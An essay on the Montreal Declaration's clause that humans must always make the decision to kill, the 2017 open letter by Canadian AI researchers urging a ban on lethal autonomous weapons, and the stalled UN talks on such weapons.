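# The Montreal Declaration's rule on decisions to kill and the Canadian researchers' campaign against autonomous weapons

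## Autonomous weapons, the UN talks and Montreal in November 2017

The Université de Montréal launched the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a set of ten ethical principles, in December 2018. A clause in the ninth principle, on responsibility, reserves any decision to kill to human beings. In November 2017, five Canadian AI researchers had written an open letter asking Prime Minister Justin Trudeau to support an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Two of the five worked in Montreal, and one of them, Yoshua Bengio, also helped to draft the Declaration's first version. The Declaration is voluntary, whereas a ban would need a treaty, and governments were discussing the possibility of one in Geneva in 2017 under a UN convention on conventional weapons.

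### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense defines it in nearly the same way, and campaigners call it a "killer robot". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, defines it by autonomy in the "critical functions" of finding and picking a target, then using force against it. Damien Cottier (2023), in *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, compares the Defense Department and ICRC definitions and finds the same core in both. Nobody chooses the individual target, though people still program and launch the weapon and may keep the power to switch it off.

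A possible case is the reported Russian drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. Asia Times, citing the New York Times, reported that the strike killed three civilians and that the drone used AI to determine where and when to strike. Whether the drone fully meets the definition depends on how much its operators had decided before launch, because if they had chosen the petrol station, the AI only steered the drone to it.

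A remotely piloted drone such as the American Reaper has no one on board, but a crew at a ground station watches the camera feed, chooses the target and fires the missile. The drone may fly part of its route by itself, but a human still decides whether to use lethal force.

Software that recommends targets falls outside the definition because it doesn't carry out the attack. For example, a program might sort through surveillance images and flag a building as a probable weapons store, and an officer then decides whether to order a strike. But an officer who has twenty seconds for each recommendation may end up approving whatever appears on the screen.

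States have never agreed on a legal definition of autonomous weapons. The UN expert group in Geneva has settled for a "working characterization", and its chair explains what this covers in a UN transcript from September 2026, which is machine-made, so the wording is approximate. The characterization depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The hard case is a weapon sent against several targets at once. It falls outside the characterization if the people planning the attack have picked out the group of targets themselves, such as one particular enemy formation, but inside if they have only named a class of objects, such as tanks, and the system works out which ones to hit.

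States disagree even about the word "lethal". Most wanted to drop it, but according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, a few states, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States, insisted on keeping it, arguing that it is in the group's mandate and title. The choice matters because a strict reading of "lethal" could exempt weapons built to destroy equipment, even if people are next to it.

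### Meaningful human control

The letter to Trudeau, *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence* (Kerr, Bengio and colleagues, 2017), objected to weapons that remove "meaningful human control", but not to every use of AI by armed forces. Under such control, people, not machines, should decide whether a target is legitimate and whether to use lethal force. The word "meaningful" excludes control in name only, like that of the hurried officer above. The letter does not specify how much control is enough or when people must exercise it.

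Cottier distinguishes three moments at which people can control a weapon. Engineers can restrict what it is able to attack. A commander can decide to activate it in a particular place for a particular purpose, knowing how it behaves and which civilians are nearby. Someone can also supervise it while it operates, ready to step in. An army might, for example, send a drone to hunt for air-defence radars along a short stretch of front for one hour. The engineers have limited it to radar signals and the commander has studied the area, but nobody approves the individual strike. Some governments would call that human control, while others would say that control ended at launch.

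Official positions divide along this line. At the September 2026 session, Turkey said that human control need not be constant or direct in every phase of a weapon's use. A week later, in the debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia called human control an important element but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods. Austria held that humans must always remain in control. All three can sincerely claim to favour human control, so states have agreed on the phrase much more easily than on a rule.

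Part of the disagreement is legal. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from military targets, to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the military gain, and to take precautions. Cottier accepts that a well-designed machine might meet the first requirement. But he regards the second, proportionality, as a judgement about values that no technical indicator can replace, and he concludes that at least a minimum of human control is indispensable. The argument is good, but it shows only that a person must make the judgement at some point. A commander who launches a weapon into a small, well-understood area for a short time might make it in advance. This becomes less plausible as the area gets larger and the mission longer, and Cottier himself says only that control during operation "may" be necessary.

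Russia answers that existing law already applies in full, that nobody has given a convincing reason for further restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could even reduce the harm the law exists to prevent. Cottier reports that the large military powers also fear falling behind if they fail to invest. A strict definition of control would in effect ban a class of weapons that several of them want, while a loose one would not affect their programmes.

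So the negotiators are debating how to describe human control. Cottier lists "significant" control, "effective" control and "appropriate levels of human judgement" among the candidates. The expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in its draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025). Turkey wanted it understood that such words create no legal standard beyond existing law.

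### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts or bans weapons that cause excessive injury or cannot spare civilians. It has 128 member countries. The main treaty provides a framework, and five protocols set the rules for particular kinds of weapon. One of them gives campaigners a precedent, because in it the member states pre-emptively banned blinding laser weapons in 1995. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, also pointed out in *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2017) that earlier expert groups under the convention had led to the negotiation of protocols.

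The UN talks on autonomous weapons began with three informal meetings of experts, one a year from 2014 to 2016. At the end of 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the member states replaced these with a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group is open to every member state, and its speakers are mostly diplomats. The ICRC and campaign groups attend and make statements, but only states may submit working papers. The chair, who in 2017 was Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India, drafts a report, and the delegations argue over it.

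The group cannot make law. It adopts a report and submits it to a meeting of all the member states, which decides what happens next. Its later mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This meant the experts could set out what an agreement might contain, but not decide whether it would be binding.

Both the group and the meeting of member states decide by consensus, not by vote, so a text passes only if no state objects. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that any single country can therefore block an agreement, and that whatever does pass is likely to rest on a low common denominator. The rule also applies to procedure. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Russia objected to the agenda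 on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the talks had to continue informally.

The last night of that conference shows how the rule shapes a text. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives an almost hourly account. He works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and his tone is partisan, but the Associated Press reports the same result. At about two in the morning, the draft would have had states "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol. Stanciuc cites a Brazilian diplomat who said they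 retreated because they were afraid of going home with nothing. A state with a veto seldom has to use it at the final moment, because the others have already cut the text down to what they think it will accept.

The consensus rule has defenders. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, values the convention as a place where states with very different security interests and technology deal with one another directly. A treaty that the leading military powers refused to join would not bind the countries most likely to build these weapons. Consensus keeps those countries in the talks, but it also lets each of them stop the work.

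### The forum, the letter and the first UN session

The Declaration originated at the Forum on the Socially Responsible Development of AI, which the Université de Montréal held at the city's Palais des congrès on 2 and 3 November 2017. Travers (2017), in *Montreal Forum Tackles Ethics in AI*, puts attendance at about 400 and describes discussions of cybersecurity, legal liability, bias and the future of jobs. At the close, the organisers presented a draft declaration based on seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility.

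They meant the draft to be simple, so that the public could argue about it and fill it out. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher at the university and a member of its Centre de recherche en éthique, led that consultation with Christophe Abrassart of the university's school of design. According to *Démarche et méthodologie* (Dilhac and Abrassart, 2018), more than 500 people took part in some fifteen workshops between February and October 2018, and the seven principles became ten. The university and its partner, the research funding body Fonds de recherche du Québec, released the final text on 4 December 2018. In *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Mila, the Montreal AI research institute that Bengio then headed, describes the text as a set of ethical guidelines and invites all citizens to sign. The text is not a law, and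 signing is voluntary. Dilhac and Abrassart present it as a guide open to revision.

The open letter to Trudeau is dated 2 November 2017, the day the forum opened. Bengio and Doina Precup of McGill University, who co-wrote the letter, sat on the forum's ten-member scientific committee. Bengio was also one of the nine people who drafted the preliminary declaration.

The documents do not show that the letter and the forum were planned together. The letter does not mention the forum, and Travers's report on the forum does not mention the letter. Dilhac and Abrassart trace the forum to an initiative of the university and the Fonds de recherche du Québec, and to a general concern with the social effects of AI. The letter's text suggests a simpler explanation for its timing, since the researchers used it to ask Canada to declare its support for a ban at the UN meetings later that month. Wareham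 adds that the letter became public only on 6 November, after the forum had ended and on the same day as a similar appeal from Australian researchers to their prime minister. It therefore looks as though the letter was coordinated with the Australians and timed for the UN meetings. Bengio and Precup must have known about both Montreal projects and may well have discussed them together, but shared members and a shared date do not establish more than that.

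The UN experts held their first session from 13 to 17 November, with delegates from 86 countries. An earlier session, planned for April and then for August, had been cancelled because member states did not pay their dues. Brazil, Iraq and Uganda called for a ban during the week, bringing the number of states that had done so to 22. Israel, Russia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States repeated their opposition. Wareham records that nearly all the states that spoke accepted some form of human control over weapons. On 24 November the annual meeting of the convention's members gave the group ten more days of talks in 2018 but did not instruct it to negotiate a treaty.

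## The rule that humans must make the decision to kill

The draft the organisers presented at the end of the 2017 forum had no rule about killing. Its responsibility principle was a single sentence calling on AI developers to work against the risks of their innovations. Its autonomy principle called for responsible control over the autonomy of computer systems, but neither principle mentioned weapons. By December 2018 the responsibility principle had five clauses, one of which required that humans always make the decision to kill.

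### How the rule entered the text

The rule probably did not come from the first public workshops. Déclaration de Montréal (2018), the project team's interim report of June that year, lists the sectors the workshops covered, none of them military: education, health, work, the smart city, and predictive policing and the courts. Participants chose responsibility as their priority principle more often than any other, and most wanted AI to remain a tool, with a human making the final decision. That wish could explain the final text's general clause on human decisions, but not its separate clause on killing.

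Gibert (2018), in *Rapport de la coconstruction en ligne et des mémoires reçus*, summarises the answers of 83 people to an online questionnaire with 35 questions, five on each principle of the draft. Under well-being, the team asked whether it was acceptable for an autonomous weapon to kill a human being, or an animal. A very strong majority answered no, often with exclamation marks, though Gibert gives no count. They wanted whoever kills to be fully aware of the act and to bear moral responsibility for it. One respondent feared an arms race and programming errors, and another imagined a rogue programmer secretly building neo-Nazi views into a weapon. A few would let a machine kill animals to control their population.

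Some respondents disagreed. One asked what was wrong with a weapon that decides better than a human. Another would have accepted an autonomous weapon wherever a human may rightly kill. A third saw no reason why humans should "always occupy a privileged position" in killing other humans. This respondent conceded that AI was not ready in 2018 but expected that it would be, and thought the difficulty would be knowing when. These answers expose a weakness in the majority's case, because better engineering could reduce programming errors and better security could stop rogue programmers. Of the majority's objections, only the demand that someone be morally aware of the killing would still apply to a machine that made no mistakes.

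The team also received about fifteen written submissions. According to Gibert's summary, one of them, the report of a discussion evening at the Université du Québec à Montréal, mentioned killer robots as a possible result of AI development. Gibert connects this with a more widespread worry that humans will unload their responsibilities onto machines. The Montreal AI Ethics Meetup found the draft's promise to work against risks too weak and wanted those responsible to answer for the results.

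The 83 people who filled in the long questionnaire on the project's website chose to do so, and several already knew a good deal about AI, so they cannot represent Quebec or any wider population. Their answers show which arguments the drafters had in front of them, but not how common each view was. A 2018 Ipsos poll in 26 countries is a better guide to opinion, although the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned it. According to Amnesty International's *Public opposition to killer robots grows while states continue to drag their feet*, 61% of people opposed lethal autonomous weapons, and two-thirds of them were most concerned that machines should not be allowed to kill. The Montreal respondents therefore leaned the same way as the wider public, perhaps more heavily.

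Ariane Quintal, Matthew Sample and Eric Racine objected to the whole procedure in their submission. They supported public consultation but suspected that this one served to legitimise an existing document, because the seven ready-made principles would steer the debate. They wrote that the public should have helped to decide the contents from the start. Their complaint applies only partly to the rule on killing, since the draft contained nothing on that subject to steer the debate. But the Declaration's team did choose the question about weapons, and asked only whether such killing was acceptable. It did not ask people to choose between a ban, a human decision for each target and a human decision at launch, which are the options people really disagree about.

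It is unclear why the drafters added the rule. The Declaration does not give reasons for individual clauses, and Gibert records opinions without tracing what became of them. The team knew of similar ideas, because Gibert, Mondin and Chicoisne (2018) had compared seven earlier texts for the project in *Portrait 2018 des recommandations internationales en éthique de l’IA* and found the idea of human control in several. The engineers' association IEEE, for example, wanted AI always to remain subordinate to human judgement. Bengio, who had co-written the letter to Trudeau, was also on the team that wrote the final text. He may have pressed for the clause, but that is a guess. The best hint of a reason is in the introduction to the interim report, which argues that calculating consequences is not enough to settle whether to use nuclear weapons, and that choosing the goals of social life is a task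 for human intelligence.

### The five clauses

The responsibility principle opens with a general demand that AI must not lessen human responsibility when someone has to make a decision. In the English text of the Montréal Declaration (2018), five clauses follow. They refer to an artificial intelligence system (AIS), which means any computing system that uses AI algorithms. In paraphrase:

1. Only humans can be responsible for decisions that stem from an AIS's recommendations, and for the actions that follow.
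2. When a decision affects a person's life, quality of life or reputation, a human must take the final decision "where time and circumstance permit", and that decision should be free and informed.
3. Humans must always make the decision to kill, and must not transfer responsibility for it to an AIS.
4. People who authorise an AIS to commit a crime, or negligently let it commit one, are responsible for the crime.
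5. When a reliable AIS does harm although people used it as intended, it is not reasonable to blame those who developed or used it.

Unlike the general clause on final decisions, the rule on killing has no exception for urgency. The general clause allows a car's emergency brake to act before the driver has time to think. But the rule on killing requires a human to decide whether an air-defence system fires on an approaching aircraft with a pilot on board, even if there are only seconds to react. The drafters either accepted this military disadvantage or did not think of it.

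The contrast is less sharp in French. In the Déclaration de Montréal (2018), the general clause has no exception for urgency, but it uses the weaker verb "devrait" (should) where the English has "must". The rule on killing is equally absolute in both languages. The French text adds that responsibility "ne peut être transférée", which can mean either that transferring it is forbidden or that it is impossible. On the second reading, an officer who left the choice to a machine would break the rule and still be responsible for the death.

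The rule does not mention weapons or war, so it also covers police robots and any machine that carries out executions. The drafters probably had human victims in mind, but the rule does not specify this. The questionnaire had included animals as well as humans, and the well-being principle covers all sentient beings, so a literal reader could apply the rule to an automated slaughterhouse.

The word "always" is also hard to reconcile with the Declaration's instructions for reading it. The ten principles have no fixed order of importance, and readers may give one more weight than another according to the circumstances. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, a reader could give well-being more weight than responsibility and set the rule on killing aside, which is roughly what the dissenting respondents had proposed. But the instructions also require a coherent interpretation,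 and reading "always" as "usually" is hardly coherent. The better reading is that readers may weigh the principles in general, but that this clause settles the question of killing. The Declaration names no body that could confirm this reading.

Anyone who says that humans must always make the decision to kill needs a reason that does not depend on how accurate the machines are. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, argues that a machine cannot understand or respect the value of the life it takes because it is not a living being. An artillery shell cannot do so either, so the argument works only if the machine, unlike the shell, determines who dies.

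### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a case in which a machine causes harm and no human can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument about such cases in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the premise that a war is just only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. If a weapon truly chooses for itself, its programmers cannot foresee or control its choices, and they may have warned the army about this. The officer who sends it out does not control those choices either. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Since nobody can justly be held responsible, Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is wrong.

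The Declaration rules out the same candidates for responsibility. It allows only humans to be responsible, which excludes the machine, and its clause on reliable systems excuses the developers and the users. The glossary of the French text defines reliability as a probability of success between 51% and 100%, which is a very low standard for a weapon.

A high accuracy figure can be misleading, because a weapon can be reliable under the glossary's definition even if most of its strikes hit civilians. Suppose that a weapon classifies 95% of vehicles correctly, and that 20 of the 1,000 vehicles in its area are military. It will recognise 19 of the 20 but also mistake 49 of the 980 civilian vehicles for military ones, so about seven in ten of the vehicles it strikes would be civilian.

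Parts of the Montreal Declaration could help close the gap. Its prudence principle requires an AIS to meet strict reliability standards and undergo testing before it reaches the market, so an army could hardly use a 51% success rate as an excuse. The clause on reliable systems also concerns blame, which is narrower than responsibility. Even if nobody was at fault, an officer may have to explain a strike and face an inquiry, and the state may owe compensation. Governments have taken a similar position in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023 and which calls for accountability through a responsible human chain of command.

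Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reject Sparrow's argument itself in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They think the crucial question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, especially between soldiers and civilians. Public authorities can limit how often it may fail, as they do for other engineered products. If a weapon whose failure rate is within a fair limit kills someone wrongly, there may be nobody to blame, but using it was not necessarily wrong. The clause on reliable systems fits this view well. But they also hold that the public has a duty to regulate how such weapons are designed and made, and without strict regulation their reply would excuse far too much.

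The rule on killing should prevent most of these cases, because it requires a human to make the decision to kill. An officer who examines a target and orders a strike has made that decision and can answer for it. But if launching an autonomous weapon counts as the decision to kill, the rule no longer prevents the gap in responsibility.

### A weapon that searches for an hour

Suppose an operator launches a drone that searches ten square kilometres for an hour and strikes any vehicle that matches the profile of a mobile rocket launcher. Forty minutes after launch, it finds a long truck beside a farmhouse, matches it to the profile and destroys it, killing the driver. Nobody approves the strike itself. Did a human make the decision to kill?

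Arguably, the operator did so at two o'clock. The operator meant to kill the crews of vehicles of this kind and accepted that the drone would find them. An artillery officer who shells a crossroads does not know each driver either. The rule also refers to "the decision to kill" in the singular and does not require a separate decision for each target.

But the operator did not know that the truck existed. Nobody chose it, and the driver died because an image matched a profile. Also, people launch practically every autonomous weapon, so if a human launch were enough to satisfy the rule, it would forbid only a weapon that launched itself. The drafters would hardly have added a separate clause, with the word "always" in it, just to forbid that.

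What the operator knew at launch seems a better test. If a reconnaissance crew had just watched three rocket launchers drive into an empty valley, the drone would be carrying out a choice that a human had already made. The general clause on final decisions supports this test, because it covers decisions that affect a person's life, including decisions to kill, and calls for them to be informed. In the farmhouse case the operator did not know about the truck, so the rule requires another decision at 2.40. If the enemy has jammed the radio link by then, the drone must not fire.

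Armies would find that burdensome, and many governments would not read the rule this way. A state that requires a human decision at launch and one that requires it at 2.40 could both endorse the Declaration's sentence. If a decision at launch is enough and the truck turns out to belong to a farmer, the clause on reliable systems may excuse everyone involved, which is the problem Sparrow raised.

### Approving a machine's list

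Requiring a human to approve each strike does not guarantee that a human makes the decision. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. One intelligence officer told the magazine that he spent about twenty seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army denied using an AI system to identify militants. If the report is right, a human approved each name, but twenty seconds left little time to check whether the target was a militant.

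An experiment suggests that such approval may add little. In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) had volunteers identify enemies and civilians in a visual task and decide whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers usually reversed their decisions, and their performance worsened substantially. This was a simulation made deliberately uncertain, and trained officers might resist bad advice better. But they would also be under more pressure and would usually have reason to think the system works.

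Quick approval therefore satisfies only the literal wording of the rule on killing. Under the Declaration, a human decision that affects a person's life should also be free and informed, and a separate principle, on democratic participation, requires that the people who use an AIS be able to understand the justification for its decisions. An officer who sees only a name and a score cannot meet that standard, but one who sees the evidence, has time to question it and can refuse without penalty probably can. A fast decision may still be adequate, since twenty seconds may be plenty of time to judge a tank that is firing. A commander could test the officers' review by adding known errors to the list and counting how many they catch.

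### What the signatories do with the principle

The Declaration leaves all this to its signatories. In *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité* (2023), Alexandre Bretel, a doctoral student in AI ethics at Grenoble, examined how they apply the responsibility principle. He contacted nearly 150 signatory organisations in the autumn of 2023 and conducted about ten interviews. Dilhac, who had led the work on the Declaration, was one of his supervisors.

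None of the answers that Bretel reports concerns weapons. The closest came from a company whose software goes into other firms' products. It mentioned erratic self-driving cars and faulty medical robots as possible dangers to life, and considered its own share of the responsibility small. Another interviewee cited China's use of AI against the Uyghurs and argued that companies must not let their tools be used in ways that threaten human rights. A third said designers should answer for every consequence of their algorithms, which contradicts the clause on reliable systems. The engineers in that interviewee's organisation had delegated responsibility to an ethicist.

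Bretel found that signatories often used "responsibility" to mean ethics in general, and that many had little to do with computing. Those who agreed to talk were a small and probably keen minority, and the questions he describes were about values and methods, not killing. The participants came from investment funds, software firms, start-ups, human rights institutes and support centres, among others. His list includes no army or arms manufacturer, so his study offers almost no evidence of how the rule works for the people it would constrain most.

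## The open letter to Trudeau and Montreal's part in the campaign

The Declaration applies only to organisations that choose to sign it. The open letter of 2 November 2017 went to the Canadian government, which buys weapons and can negotiate treaties. Copies went to the ministers of defence, foreign affairs, innovation and science.

### Who wrote the letter and what it asked for

Ian Kerr led the effort from the University of Ottawa, where he was a law professor and held the Canada Research Chair in Ethics, Law and Technology. He signed the letter first and was the main press contact. According to Mines Action Canada, a disarmament group, he also made the case in the Globe and Mail.

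His four co-authors were computer scientists. Yoshua Bengio held the Canada Research Chair in Statistical Learning Algorithms at the Université de Montréal. Geoffrey Hinton was an engineering fellow at Google and chief scientific adviser to the Vector Institute, an AI institute in Toronto. Rich Sutton held a chair in reinforcement learning and AI at the University of Alberta. Doina Precup held the Canada Research Chair in Machine Learning at McGill University. She also led the Montreal operation of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI experts urge for global ban on killer robots*.

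Kerr and colleagues asked Canada to announce at the UN meeting that November that it supported the call to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which would have made it the 20th country to do so. They also asked it to commit to working with other states on a new international agreement to achieve the ban. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor, listed the 19 earlier supporters in The Conversation. They included Argentina, Egypt, Mexico and Pakistan but no member of NATO, so Canada would have been the first NATO member to join them.

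*An Open Letter to the Prime Minister of Canada*, by Kerr, Bengio and colleagues, reported more than 200 signatories from the Canadian research community at its release and invited all Canadians to add their names. The university's page now lists more than 650. The first figure is the better guide to support among researchers because the second includes anyone who signed later.

Part of the letter's case came from an appeal to the UN that August. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*, reported that 116 people in robotics and AI had signed it, including Elon Musk and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Despite the headline, the appeal itself called for strict oversight, and only the accompanying press release mentioned a ban, whereas the Canadians asked for one outright.

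Walsh organised the parallel Australian letter, which 122 academics signed. It shares whole sentences with the Canadian one. Both ask the prime minister to "reclaim" the country's moral leadership, but the Australians cite nuclear non-proliferation and the Canadians cite the landmine treaty. The two groups must have worked from a common text.

### The moral line

According to the letter, weapons without meaningful human control are on the wrong side of a "clear moral line", because machines would determine who lives and dies.

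Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made the best-known case against this view in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed, and neither fear nor anger affects its decisions. If Arkin is right, more civilians would die under a ban. The argument was still in use in July 2026, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a ban and Semafor cited a roboticist's version of it.

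Kerr replied that efficacy alone can never justify "playing Russian roulette with the lives of others". He explained the comparison in an interview with the student newspaper The Fulcrum (*U of O prof, research team call for a federal ban*). He said that machine learning is meant to produce results that go beyond the original program, so a weapon that uses it may always do something that nobody expected or can explain.

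But frightened soldiers are unpredictable too. If a weapon made fewer mistakes than they do, the comparison with Russian roulette would count against the soldiers. Kerr's other claim, that delegating the decision to kill is wrong in itself, doesn't have this weakness. But he asserts it more than he argues for it, and anyone who accepts it must be willing to give up a safer weapon.

Unlike Kerr's objection to autonomous weapons, others would no longer apply if the machines became good enough. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that the AI company Anthropic refused to license its models to the Pentagon for fully autonomous lethal weapons until the models were reliable enough not to misfire on civilians or friendly soldiers.

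Some critics deny that machines spare civilians. An article in the Canadian magazine Policy Options (2025) argues that the evidence from Gaza contradicts the claim that AI prevents deadly errors. Orbit Policy's *AI for Good?*, a Canadian newsletter, repeats a judgement from the journal Nature that there is no evidence AI reduces civilian deaths. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that AI already makes war more humane, but a weaker one to Arkin, who was predicting what future robots could do. The record of the Israeli system Lavender is also weak evidence about weapons that attack by themselves, because Lavender recommended targets to officers.

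### The scale and speed of war

The letter also warned that autonomous weapons would let states fight on a larger scale than ever, and faster than humans can comprehend. It called them a possible third revolution in warfare. Walsh counts gunpowder and nuclear bombs as the first two. He classes autonomous weapons as weapons of mass destruction because one programmer could control a whole army. A general who wants a massacre today needs thousands of people to carry it out, and some may refuse.

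The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman replied to such arguments in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), doubting that a ban would much affect the states most likely to build the weapons. The letter's point about speed strengthens their objection, since a country that insists on human decisions may lose to one that does not.

The Fulcrum asked Kerr about the problem, naming Russia, China and the United States. He answered that murders still happen although Canada's Criminal Code prohibits them, and nobody considers the law a failure for that reason. A ban sets a standard and gives other states grounds for sanctions when somebody breaks it.

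Kerr's reply answers the complaint that a ban would be useless, but it does little to answer the fear that obeying one would be dangerous. Police enforce the Criminal Code against everyone in Canada, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, and no police force protects those states from the others. The reply works better for small states and arms exporters, which sanctions can hurt, than for a great power.

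Walsh responded that without a ban there would certainly be an arms race. Morris thought in 2017 that one was arguably already under way, and named Raytheon, Dassault, MiG and BAE Systems among the firms with such weapons or their precursors. In July 2026 Semafor reported that Ukraine had killed Russian soldiers with AI-powered drones as early as 2024. According to Fortune (2026), the UN and the Red Cross had still not confirmed any battlefield use a month later. The two organizations called for a mixture of bans and restrictions instead of a blanket ban. Common Dreams reported that the United States, Russia and Israel continued to resist negotiations on a binding treaty. Walsh's forecast of an arms race has held up well, but so has the objection that the leading military powers would not stop.

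### The landmine treaty

The letter cited as a precedent the Ottawa Treaty, the ban on anti-personnel landmines that Canada's foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy initiated in 1996. It also mentioned that Trudeau's father had first brought Axworthy into the cabinet. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, so the example suggests that a middle power like Canada can start a ban without waiting for the great powers.

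Canada achieved this outside the CCW, after talks under that convention had produced only weaker limits on mines. The letter praised the result but asked Canada to begin at a CCW meeting, where any state could block a ban. Its second request, for a new agreement, left room for another forum, which campaigners were demanding nine years later. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, responded to the failure in Geneva by urging frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere".

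Landmines are also easier to ban than autonomy. Anderson and Waxman pointed out that weapons become autonomous in small steps, which makes it hard to define how much autonomy is prohibited and to verify that everyone complies. An army can count its mines and destroy them in front of witnesses. But a drone that fires only on a pilot's command and one that fires by itself may be the same aircraft with different software, which its owner could change after the inspectors leave.

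Kerr drew the line at meaningful human control. This avoids having to list forbidden machines, but it makes verification harder, because inspectors would have to find out what an officer knew and decided. In an undated talk quoted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI arms race*, Bengio warned of AI's military uses and said that any treaty would need a way to verify compliance.

Walsh relies more on stigma, and cites the bans on chemical and biological weapons. The biological weapons treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years. A ban on autonomous weapons without verification could therefore restrain governments that care about their reputation, but it would do little to reassure the neighbours of governments that don't. For this reason Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty.

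### Canada's reputation in AI

The 2017 federal budget had set aside $125 million for AI research. The letter thanked Trudeau for the investment and argued that Canada would be known as a leader in AI only if it also dealt with the legal, ethical and social consequences. Kerr told The Fulcrum that responsible AI should be Canada's brand, and that this would be good for business too.

Some governments feared that a ban would hold back civilian research. Erin Hunt of Mines Action Canada replied that the Canadian and Australian letters showed this fear was misplaced, since the researchers themselves wanted a ban. Bengio had already warned in August, as Morris reported, that turning AI into weapons could harm the development of its good uses. The letters are good evidence that many researchers wanted a ban, but weaker evidence about a treaty's effects, because inspections or export controls could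 burden even laboratories that had supported it.

In University of Toronto Mississauga's *Killer apps*, Jeremy Packer, a media scholar at the University of Toronto, calls it naive to think that anyone can create a technology and keep it out of military hands. He expects armed forces to use any AI system. Walsh concedes that nobody can stop the technology, but thinks people can still make killing with it unacceptable. His reply is enough to defend a ban, which would restrict military conduct rather than laboratory research. It doesn't defend the idea of a Canadian brand, because Canada could support a ban and still supply the research on which other countries' weapons depend.

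Another obstacle, Kerr said, was that Canada's main trading partners wanted to keep their options open, and Canada would have to choose between siding with them and doing what it thought right. An appeal to reputation is a poor argument about the ethics of weapons, but it gave a prime minister who had just funded the research a practical reason to listen.

### What Montreal contributed

Bengio and Precup helped write the letter and took technical questions from the press. In a media statement, Precup said AI researchers had a moral obligation to keep the technology from being used for harm. Kerr made the legal argument and did most of the public advocacy. The two Montreal researchers, along with Hinton and Sutton, gave the letter its scientific authority.

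Element AI, the Montreal company Bengio had co-founded, also signed the August 2017 appeal, so its signatories could say that Canadian firms shared their concern. In July 2018 Bengio and Element AI signed a pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio among Canadians signing global pledge against AI weaponry* put the total at 2,400 researchers from 36 countries and more than 160 companies and organisations. The Vector Institute and the Ontario firm Clearpath Robotics also signed.

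The letter was a request for government action, but the signatories of the pledge promised that they themselves would not take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. They also agreed that nobody should delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine. The Declaration's rule on killing, which appeared five months later, is very similar. Bengio is an obvious link between the two texts, but that does not prove that the drafters took the rule from the pledge.

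No institution enforces the pledge, though researchers can put pressure on one another. Meyer (2018) recalls in *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone* that dozens of experts boycotted the South Korean university KAIST earlier that year over its reported work with an arms company. KAIST denied that it was building killer robots and promised not to research autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

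In December 2018, when the Declaration came out, Bengio (2018) wrote in the article *The Montréal Declaration* that lethal autonomous weapons had concerned him from the start. His moral reason was that machines do not understand the human and moral context, and his security reason was that the weapons could destabilise the world order. The moral reason depends on the limits of machines, so technical progress could weaken it more easily than it could weaken Kerr's. The article presents the Declaration as a basis for new rules and laws but does not mention the rule on killing or call for a weapons treaty.

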